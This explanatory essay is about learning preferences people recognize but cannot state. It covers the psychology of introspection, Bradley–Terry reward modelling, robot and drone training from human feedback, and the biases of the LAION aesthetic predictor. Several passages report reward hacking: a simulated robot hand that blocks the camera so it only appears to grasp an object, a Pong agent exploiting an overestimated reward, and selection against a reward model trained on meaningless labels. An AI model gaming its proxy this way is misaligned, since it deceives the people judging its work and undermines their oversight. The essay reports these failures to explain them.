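# Learning Preferences People Can Recognize but Cannot Articulate

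## What does it mean to recognize a preference without being able to state it?

A tacit preference is one that a person can act on when shown options but cannot state as a rule. For example, someone might immediately prefer one of two portraits of the same sitter. When asked why, they say that its colors are warmer, even though they had just rejected a portrait with still warmer colors. Their explanation is poor evidence of what they like, though the choice itself may be good evidence.

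Companies that build image generators and chatbots collect many choices like this one. They train a model to predict the choices, then train the generator or chatbot to produce what the model predicts people will choose. This method is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes a portrait good. But it assumes that people's quick choices reflect something steady enough to learn. Philosophers and psychologists debated that assumption long before anyone built such a system, and their evidence is mixed.

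### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known wording in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In his example, which the website Knowledge Jump quotes, people can recognize a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how they do it.

In a separate paper on tacit knowing, Polanyi proposed a reason people can recognize things they cannot describe. People who recognize a whole rely on its parts without attending to them. They can describe what they attend to, but they are uncertain or entirely ignorant about what they merely rely on. Turning their attention to a single part does not help, because the part then loses the meaning it had in the whole. If that is right, asking people to explain a judgment might disturb it, a possibility psychologists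 later tested. People can check whether a face they recognize belongs to a friend, but there may be no similar way to check their taste in portraits.

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) made a stronger claim about taste in particular. He distinguished two kinds of remark about a work of art. Anyone with normal eyesight can confirm that a painting uses pale blues and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to see that the painting is serene or lacks balance. Sibley accepted that the serenity depends on the colors and the figures, but he denied that any list of such features, however long, could oblige a person to agree that the painting is serene.

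Sibley compared words like "delicate" with words like "intelligent". Nobody can fully define intelligence either, but skill at chess counts toward it and never against it, and after enough facts of that sort a person cannot sensibly deny that someone is intelligent. Evidence for delicacy does not accumulate in this way. Pale color, slimness and gentle curves are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones, and a patch of color that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. Such features can rule a description out (a painting made wholly of pale bars cannot be garish), but Sibley held that, apart from a few marginal cases, they are never enough to show that one applies.

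Sibley also imagined a man without taste who wants to hide it. By watching others, the man works out rules for when to say "delicate", and he is often right. But he is still guessing, and a slight change in the object can make his rules fail without warning. A model that predicts taste from pixels is in roughly the same position. It could be right most of the time, but Sibley's argument gives a reason to expect mistakes on pictures that differ slightly from the ones it was trained on.

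It is unclear how far this argument applies to preferences. Sibley was writing about the ability to notice qualities, and he expressly set personal liking aside. In a footnote, he quoted the philosopher Arnold Isenberg's view that no plain description could assure people in advance that they would like a work better. Sibley called this view "highly questionable". Someone who wants a portrait with a dog in it, for example, can easily state that preference. The argument applies to liking only to the extent that liking depends on qualities such as grace or balance.

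### What people say about their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) shaped the debate over whether people know the causes of their own choices. In its most famous study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People favored the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

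In another of their studies, they gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies lacked a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it made the scene stronger.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by consulting a general theory of what makes people like things, without observing the choice's actual causes. On this account, their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be prominent and plausible. The researchers admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

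Other psychologists disputed early on how broadly this conclusion applies, and the argument continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, objects that the stocking case has the wrong target. It distinguishes the psychological causes of a decision from the process of deciding, and argues that only the process is a proper object of introspection. This may well answer the challenge to introspection, but it is not much help to someone who wants to make better portraits, because that person needs to know the causes.

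There is some evidence that giving reasons for a preference changes the preference, so collecting inaccurate reasons and ignoring them may not be enough. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than students who simply rated the jams. The jams varied widely in quality. According to the video journal JoVE, seven trained tasters had ranked them 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. In the journal's teaching version of the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel put the correlation with the experts close to 0.6 for students who just tasted and under 0.2 for those who gave reasons.

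Wilson's own group pointed out that disagreeing with an expert about jam is hardly a mistake, so in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people judge their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, of which two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three were humorous. One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other wrote about their choice of degree. Each student then picked a poster in private to take home. One of the paintings was chosen by 14 of the 22 students who had analyzed the posters (64 percent) and 20 of the 21 who had not (95 percent). An average of 25 days later, a caller who did not know which group each student had been in asked whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall and how much they liked it. The students who had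 analyzed the posters were less satisfied with their choice.

The students' written reasons suggest an explanation, which is that the appeal of a funny poster is easier to put into words than the appeal of a Monet. The students listed about twice as many reasons for liking the funny posters as for disliking them, but nearly equal numbers for and against the paintings. Their ratings then closely followed their written reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues believed that the students' original preferences returned once the reasons had faded, but said that this still needed a direct test. They also reported that dwelling on a feeling without explaining it does not have the same effect, and they expected no harm where reasons are easy to find, as with a can opener. Students who had taken more art courses seemed less affected, but the groups were too small to support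 a firm conclusion.

In five experiments, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, found that people who deliberated were less consistent in their preferences. The objects included paintings, Chinese ideograms, apartments and jellybeans, according to *Trust your gut* (2009), a press summary. Anyone who collects votes on pictures would therefore probably do better to ask for the vote before the reason.

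These studies compare groups, so they cannot show that any particular person's explanation was false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, the participant pointed to the more attractive one, and the experimenter slid that photograph across the table. On three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants then explained their choice while holding a picture they had not chosen. The 120 participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent even when later reports were counted. They explained the swapped faces with as much detail and confidence as their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they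 had chosen a blonde. Others still described the face they had originally picked, so the first impression had not always vanished.

Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found it again when they swapped jams and teas after people had tasted or smelled them. People detected no more than a third of the swaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of work that produces training data for chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons displayed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They objected to 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One worker chose a sensible answer to why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the rejected answer, in which Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

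Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) present good evidence in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people often notice a swap and keep quiet, although Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with participants had ruled this out. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time. Once they knew about the manipulation, they correctly picked out 83 percent of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures that they did not remark on. Of the ten people who had said nothing throughout, nine said they had taken the swaps for part of the experiment.

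A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, was closer to the original and gave a weaker result. Participants' pupils still widened, but they could later identify only 29 percent of the swaps they had let pass. The photograph experiment had asked participants to guess which picture was rated higher in a competition, rather than which one they preferred. The way the experimenters make the change also matters. In *Depolarizing American voters*, which altered people's answers to a political survey, participants corrected 12 percent of the changes when the experimenters used a magic trick on paper and 41 percent in a second version without the trick.

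The original 13 percent therefore probably understates how often people notice a swap. But the criticism does not make their explanations more reliable. Eight of the ten silent participants in the photograph experiment said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. On a real labeling site, nobody swaps the options, and the site records each click before anyone explains it. Choice blindness by itself is therefore stronger evidence against the written reasons than against the votes.

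### Three situations that leave the same record

A vote records only that a person saw two portraits and chose, say, the left one. The choice could come from a stable preference the person can't put into words, a preference they made up when asked, or one side of a disagreement between people.

Someone with a stable preference would choose the same portrait next week, even if the pictures switched sides and a different person asked. The students who gave no reasons seem to have had a stable preference for Monet and Van Gogh, since nearly all of them chose alike and were still fairly content weeks later. Learning from choices is well suited to such preferences, because the choices carry information that an interview would miss or distort, and collecting more of them brings the model closer to the person's taste.

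The stocking shoppers are the clearest example of a preference made up on the spot. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers favored those on the right. A model trained on their choices would also favor the right-hand side, and it would predict the next shopper's choice rather well. High accuracy on new votes therefore doesn't show that a model has learned real preferences if researchers collected those votes in the same way. Random noise averages out as votes accumulate, but Wu argues that errors from framing and setting do not. Shuffling the positions would fix the problem in the stocking case, but other influences are harder to find.

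A made-up preference can also become a real one. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people come to like an option more after being led to believe they chose it. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) suggests that people learn their own tastes partly by observing their own choices, much as they learn other people's tastes. On that view, discovering a preference is not sharply distinct from producing one, and a long session of comparisons might change the taste it is meant to measure.

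When raters disagree, their pooled votes can look like those of one person who cannot decide, even if each rater is consistent. For example, one rater may always prefer an austere portrait while another always prefers a lush one. A model trained on their pooled votes gives both portraits a middling score, which is wrong for each rater. Collecting more votes will not fix this unless the data also identify who cast them.

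To separate the cases, a researcher has to show the same pair to the same person more than once, and to several people. Wu notes that the usual procedure assumes one judgment per pair is enough. In Wu's experiment, the workers agreed with the existing labels on the chatbot answers only 56 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The workers may have had different tastes from the original raters, or people may have had no settled preference about many of the pairs, and one judgment from each side is not enough to tell which.

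### The parts of a system that learns from choices

The generator is the model that produces the images or text. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a picture is left. A reward model is a separate model that gives each output a number meant to predict how much people would like it. Builders of reward models for images often start from CLIP, which places images and texts in one numerical space, so that a photograph of a dog lands close to the words that describe it.

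Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or toward a narrower goal. Reinforcement learning is one way to do it. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The score here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking is raising a proxy's score without improving what it stands for, or while harming it. Wu deliberately produced an extreme case by training reward models on chatbot comparisons with some of the labels reversed at random. When half were reversed, the labels held no information about what anyone preferred. Wu then used the reward model trained on those labels to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate answers. The more candidates there were, the higher the winner scored. But a second reward model, trained on the original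 labels and used as the standard of quality, scored those winners no higher than randomly drawn answers.

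## How do choices between two options become a score?

A reward model gives each portrait a numerical score, even though people only vote on the portraits. The usual method of turning votes into scores is nearly a century old and grew out of a psychologist's interest in why people contradict themselves.

### Thurstone's noisy comparison

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, observed that someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions will not always pick the same one. He inferred that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time, and that the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. Their choice will therefore change often if the specimens are similar in quality, but rarely if one is much better. This inconsistency can be used to score the specimens, because the more reliably the person picks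 one over the other, the further apart the two must be on the scale. Thurstone called the scale an artificial construct and admitted to having "not the remotest idea" what, if anything, it corresponded to in the body or brain.

To put this in symbols, suppose portrait A has a fixed score $s_A$, and a viewer's impression of it on any occasion is $s_A$ plus a random error. The viewer chooses A over B when A makes the higher impression. How often that happens depends on how the errors vary. Thurstone used the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The answer is simpler if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Write $a=e^{s_A}$ and $b=e^{s_B}$. The chance that B's impression falls below some level $t$ is then $e^{-be^{-t}}$, and the density of A's impression at $t$ is $ae^{-t}e^{-ae^{-t}}$. Multiplying the two, adding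 up over every $t$ and substituting $u=e^{-t}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-(a+b)u}\,du=\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the higher-scoring option beats the other. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to derive it, including one that explains the Gumbel errors psychologically. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its errors follow the bell curve, but if it is the strongest of them, the errors usually follow the Gumbel distribution.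 It is unclear which is closer to how people look at a portrait, but the choice makes little practical difference because the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 choices, B beats C in 7 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C. The odds are 8 to 2, or 4, for A over B and 7 to 3, or about 2.33, for B over C. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Gaps add, so odds multiply, and A's odds against C are 4 × 2.33, or about 9.3. A should therefore beat C about 90 percent of the time. Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve, gives 91 percent. The small number of votes matters much more than the choice of curve, because with ten votes per pair, a rough 95 percent interval for the prediction runs from 54 to 99 percent.

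If C's score is 0, then B's is 0.85 and A's is 2.23. But scores of 100, 100.85 and 102.23 would predict the same votes, because the votes determine only the differences between scores. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a high score does not show that a picture is good. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, notes that the winning answer in a pair may just be the less incorrect one.

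If raters only compare pictures made from the same prompt, we can't tell from their votes whether the best castle picture is better than the best dog picture. Adding 5 to the score of every castle picture would not change any of the model's predictions.

A large gap between scores also doesn't mean that people feel strongly. If everyone slightly prefers the portrait without a smudge, it wins every vote, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. If half the viewers strongly prefer one portrait and half strongly prefer the other, the best-fitting gap is zero.

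### Training a network on the votes

Three portraits need only three scores, but a generator can produce any number of new portraits, and the reward model has to score ones that nobody has voted on. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model was in over 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its score directly. In typical training data for a reward model, each output appears in only one.

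The solution is to have a neural network compute the score from the features of the output, so that a vote on one portrait also affects the scores of similar portraits. For a prompt $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}},$$

where $r$ is the network's score. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of this quantity over all votes. If the network already scores the winner 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the loser 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Votes that the network already predicts confidently hardly change it, and surprising votes change it most. A surprising vote may be informative, but it may also be a slip of the finger.

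Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the predictions of such a network approach the true choice probabilities as the number of votes grows. They also argue that the exact formula isn't needed to pick the best of several outputs, because any score that ranks the outputs correctly will do. In more than 12,000 training runs on language-model data, they found that an ordinary classifier was an effective alternative.

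### Majorities that run in a circle

Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's choices, however much data is collected. Suppose three raters rank three portraits. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

By the rule for multiplying odds, A should beat C with odds of 4 to 1, but its actual odds are 1 to 2. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the fitted scores depend only on which options were compared and how many comparisons each one won. Here each portrait wins three of its six comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, when the real split is 67–33. Adding a thousand more raters with the same three tastes would not change that prediction.

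The formula is only part of the problem, since whichever portrait wins, two of the three raters prefer the same other portrait. But the equal scores also hide this conflict, because three portraits that nobody can tell apart would get the same scores.

### Choices, ratings and demonstrations

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that people are often much noisier when they give numbers than when they choose between two options. In experiments on a variety of tasks, the average error per answer was often significantly higher for ratings than for choices. This weakens the argument for asking people to rate options from 1 to 10, which is that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and that anyone can turn ratings into choices by sorting them but can't turn choices into ratings.

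One reason to ask for choices instead of ratings is that a rater has to keep a private scale steady. One person's 7 is another person's 5, and the same person may become stricter after an hour. A choice largely avoids this problem, because a generous mood raises the rater's opinion of both portraits. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that choices are easier or faster to make, so the same budget buys more of them. But each rating carries more information than a choice, so choices are better only if they are sufficiently less noisy.

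Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent ratings. They then removed human error by training the reward model with a simulator's exact scores in place of human judgments. On robot tasks, a model that learned to predict which clip had the higher score still worked much better than one that learned to predict the scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. On video games, neither approach was consistently better.

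According to Lambert, most developers of language models now train on choices and keep any ratings as supplementary information. Some ask people how much better one answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but then train only on which answer was preferred, discarding the strength of the preference.

Demonstrations are the most demanding kind of feedback to give, because a person has to produce a good example instead of recognizing one. A demonstration provides far more information than a single choice, but it also includes whatever the demonstrator did badly. Some tasks are almost impossible to demonstrate. A person who can see that a backflip is clumsy may not know how to control a jointed mechanical leg to do a better one.

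Choices can be very cheap to collect. Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Judging chatbot answers costs much more. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and buyers often discard much of the first few batches.

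### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

The best-known early success of this method was training Hopper, a simulated robot that consists of a single jointed leg, to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but may be unable to demonstrate it.

Hopper's policy, the network that chooses its movements, starts by choosing them at random. The system shows a person two clips of Hopper moving, each 1 to 2 seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls it a tie or says they can't tell. If they can't tell, the system discards the pair. A reward model learns from these answers. It scores every moment of each clip, adds up the scores and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. At the same time, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted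 reward. The person therefore soon sees clips of a slightly better robot, and their answers train the reward model to distinguish a fair attempt from a good one.

The researchers adjusted the basic method to assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 percent. They also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most, although choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

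According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do another after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In that time it practiced for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula rewarded backward rotation, gave more reward at greater heights, and included two smaller terms. It worked, but they found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant".

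The hand-written version shows that a backflip can be described. The researchers left elegance out of their formula, and elegance is the part that resembles taste. But the evidence for the first flip's elegance is thin. The people who preferred that flip belonged to the team that had supplied the votes, and OpenAI reported no comparison by people whose judgments had not trained the reward model.

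Tasks with a known score provide firmer evidence. On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning by using 700 human choices in place of the true reward, though they ran each task only once with human feedback. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, apparently because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

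The researchers also tried collecting all the choices at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the policy keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate the value of situations that nobody has judged. Sometimes the estimate is too high, and the policy learns to seek out those situations. With continued feedback, a person would see the endless rally and vote against it.

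OpenAI described another failure that continued feedback did not prevent. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The votes had measured how the clip looked, which is a problem when the robot needs to hold something, though not when the goal is an attractive portrait. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

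### Acrobatic drone flight

Looks matter more in acrobatic flight, where two drones can both complete a loop but one can fly it more gracefully. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) first wrote a conventional reward for flying repeated vertical loops. It rewarded speed along a circle and penalized leaving the circle's plane or giving jittery commands. The reward's designer then compared 1,064 pairs of short simulator clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. This took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the training.

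Excluding ties, this person's choices agreed with their own reward only 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula failed to capture qualities such as smoothness and timing. This is plausible and fits the evidence that people are poor at stating what they like, but the experiment did not measure how often the annotator would repeat a choice, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency. The annotator also chose the first clip 519 times and the second 405 times, perhaps because of a mild position bias, like that of the stocking shoppers, or because of how the software ordered the clips.

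The team's learning method, REC, goes back to Thurstone's bell curve. Five networks score each moment of flight. Their average serves as the score, and the extent of their disagreement serves as the size of the error. For two clips with total scores $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the predicted probability that the first one wins is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

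where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the networks disagree a lot, the prediction moves toward 50 percent. The drone also earns a bonus for trying maneuvers on which they disagree, and the system resets the worst network before each round of retraining.

To test the method, Merk and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial choices from the hand-written reward, trained a drone on them, and scored it with the same reward. With REC, the drone scored 88.4 percent as high as one trained directly on the reward, compared with 55.2 percent for an earlier method that used the Bradley–Terry formula. These percentages measure how well each method recovered a known rule from choices, not whether people enjoyed the flights. They are also averages of three runs that varied widely. Adding the bonus without the resetting step lowered the score from 281 to 154 points, and with so few runs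 it is hard to tell which part of the method caused the improvement.

The demonstration on real hardware is more convincing. A 220-gram drone flew continuous loops using the policy trained on human choices, with no further training outside the simulator. It also flew a vertical figure eight for which nobody had written a reward, so choices alone were enough to specify a new maneuver. It is not yet known whether independent viewers would prefer these flights, and Merk and colleagues left studies with more annotators to future work. They also note that an annotator sees the drone's path from one viewpoint and cannot see how much energy it uses.

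### What has to be true of the votes

The Bradley–Terry model places every option on one scale and treats departures from it as random error. Thurstone attributed this error to variation in a single person's impressions. Sun and colleagues derive the same formula for a crowd of raters who each answer consistently but have different biases, so pooled votes can hide a disagreement. Thurstone considered it safe to pool judges only if the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular elements of a specimen. The raters who like austere portraits and those who like lush ones are split in this way.

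Even one person's taste may not fit on one scale. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, lists the conditions under which economists can represent preferences by a single number, and argues that essentially none of them hold for the data used to train chatbots. People judge tone, length, honesty and other qualities together, and the reward model combines them into one score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a broader model that treats the reward as a probability distribution. The distribution can represent uncertainty about a score, but it does not by itself separate the qualities that went into it.

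For clips of movement, the standard method also assumes that every moment counts equally toward the total score. People may care far more about a stumble at the end than about an uneventful second before it. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) let the reward model weight the moments and take earlier ones into account. They trained it on the same human choices as a standard model. On tasks where a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze, the average score rose from 20 with the standard model to 49 with theirs, compared with 59 for training on the true reward. The gain was negligible on object-handling tasks, so equal weighting seems to do serious harm only in some settings.

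Choices also have to be reasonably stable. Random mistakes are tolerable because they mainly shrink the gaps between scores. If a fifth of all votes are coin tosses, a pair that would otherwise split 90 to 10 splits 82 to 18, and the order stays the same. But if tastes change during a long session, the model learns an average of the earlier and later tastes, which may match neither.

Finally, the odds between two portraits must not depend on what else is on the screen. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this condition, now called Luce's choice axiom, the basis of his own derivation of the model in 1959. But suppose viewers split evenly between an austere portrait and a lush one, and someone adds a near copy of the lush one. Under the axiom, each portrait should now get a third of the votes. The austere portrait would more likely keep its half, while the two lush ones share the rest. A model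 that learned from those votes would give the austere portrait odds of 2 to 1 against either lush one, although viewers shown only the austere portrait and one lush one would still split evenly. This problem matters particularly for image generators, because many show people several pictures for the same prompt and record which one they pick.

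## What do image aesthetic predictors measure?

An aesthetic predictor is a reward model that scores an image for visual appeal alone, without using a prompt. The best-known ones were trained on ratings from 1 to 10. Reward models trained on choices between generated images came later. Developers use aesthetic predictors to judge generated images and to select a generator's training images.

### Votes in a photography contest

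Most of the ratings come from dpchallenge.com, a photography contest website. The site announces a theme, such as "Skyscape", and members enter photographs and score the entries from 1 to 10. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) collected about 255,000 of these photographs and their votes. Each photograph had at least 78 votes, and 210 on average, so a few careless voters would have little effect on its mean score.

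But voters can disagree much more about one photograph than about another with the same average score. Murray and colleagues compared photographs with similar averages and found that voters tended to agree about conventional subjects and styles and to disagree about edgy ones. One entry for the theme "Faceless" averaged 5.46, almost exactly the average for the whole collection. Its votes had a standard deviation of 2.3 points (a variance of 5.27), compared with about 1.4 points for a typical photograph. Judging by the comments, many voters found the picture funny and others may have found it rude. A model trained on averages learns to give it the same score as a photograph that most voters found ordinary.

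The theme also affects the votes. "At Rest", "Despair" and "Fear" were among the lowest-scoring contests, with averages of about 4.8. Murray and colleagues suggest that such gloomy themes pull the scores down, and the photography was probably no worse. Voters disagreed unusually little in contests with no set subject, perhaps because in other contests they were also judging how well an entry fitted the theme. Earlier researchers had ignored this kind of context, and the team warned that this made it "difficult to understand what the aesthetic classifiers really model".

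Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, tried to keep the disagreement by predicting the whole distribution of votes. They took networks that had already learned to recognize objects and replaced the last layer with ten outputs, one for each possible score. In training, they compared the predicted votes with the real ones by the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one pile of votes into another:

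$$\mathrm{EMD}=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left|F(k)-\hat F(k)\right|^{r}\right)^{1/r},$$

where $F(k)$ is the real share of votes at or below $k$, $\hat F(k)$ is the predicted share, and $r$ was 2 in training. Suppose every voter gave a photograph a 5. If the network predicts that everyone will give it a 6, the two shares differ at only one score. If it predicts that everyone will give it a 10, they differ at five, and the sum is five times as large. The usual loss for sorting images into categories would treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

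On photographs held back from training, the best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the real averages but only 0.23 with the real standard deviations. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the network accounted for, which was about 40 percent for averages and 5 percent for disagreement. Even a model that learns from every vote may be poor at predicting which pictures will divide people.

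Talebi and Milanfar also used the scores to edit photographs. They tried 726 combinations of detail, shadow and brightness settings on each picture and looked for the one with the highest score. High contrast and exaggerated detail tended to score highest, which matched the contest votes.

### A single direction in CLIP's space

The most influential aesthetic predictor outputs one number instead of a distribution. It comes from LAION, a nonprofit that compiles links to captioned images on the web for others to train models on. A developer who posts as RiversHaveWings (2021) had taken a similar approach earlier, in December 2021, fitting an ordinary linear regression to predict each AVA photograph's average rating from its CLIP representation. The regression gave a direction in CLIP's space, and moving a generated image along it made the image more "aesthetic".

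LAION's founder described the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor eight months later. According to Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, the first version learned from just 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images. The second added many more of these ratings, the AVA photographs and a set of rated logos. CLIP turns an image into a list of 768 numbers, and the predictor turns that list into a score. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers of calculation, but a programmer has disabled the nonlinear steps between them. Without those steps, five layers can do no more than one, and the whole predictor reduces to a weighted sum,

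$$s(x)=w\cdot e(x)+b,$$

where $e(x)$ is CLIP's list for image $x$, rescaled to length 1, $w$ is a fixed list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Because $e(x)$ always has the same length, the score depends only on the angle between $e(x)$ and $w$. In other words, the predictor ranks all images by how closely they point in one direction.

In Sibley's example, pale color can make one picture delicate and another insipid. A weighted sum cannot count the same feature in favor of one picture and against another, so the predictor can reflect how the color combines with a picture's other features only if CLIP's numbers already encode it. CLIP learned those numbers by matching pictures to captions, not from anyone's taste.

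### From scores to training data

Schuhmann used the predictor to cut LAION's 2.37 billion images with English captions into nested subsets by minimum score. About half scored at least 4.5, and about a quarter (600 million) scored at least 5. 12 million scored at least 6, and 625,000, or roughly one in 3,800, scored at least 6.5.

The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, used the cutoff of 5. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the training stages, which began with 431,000 steps on images not filtered by aesthetic score. The next 515,000 steps used only images that scored above 5, were large, and were probably free of watermarks. For version 1.4, the developers added 225,000 steps on the 5+ subset, so about 63 percent of that version's training steps used images the predictor had selected. Version 2.0 used a looser cutoff of 4.5, according to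 Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*.

Developers have since become secretive about training data, so outsiders can't tell how many current generators depend on the predictor. Researchers still use its scores to grade generated images and still fine-tune generators on the 6.5+ subset.

### The audit of 2026

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined what the predictor scores highly in three collections: the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset, about 1.2 billion web images scoring 4.5 or more; 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art; and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose paintings are mainly Western and modern. They focused on the 6.5 cutoff because researchers commonly take it to mean high quality.

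Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or above. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors and 15 photographs, mostly landscapes and portraits. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of them. All 177 were by Western or Japanese artists, and none came from the departments of African, Oceanian and ancient American art, Islamic art or Egyptian art. The table gives Taylor and colleagues' counts for some of the 19 departments.

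| Department | Images | Median score | 6 or above | 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
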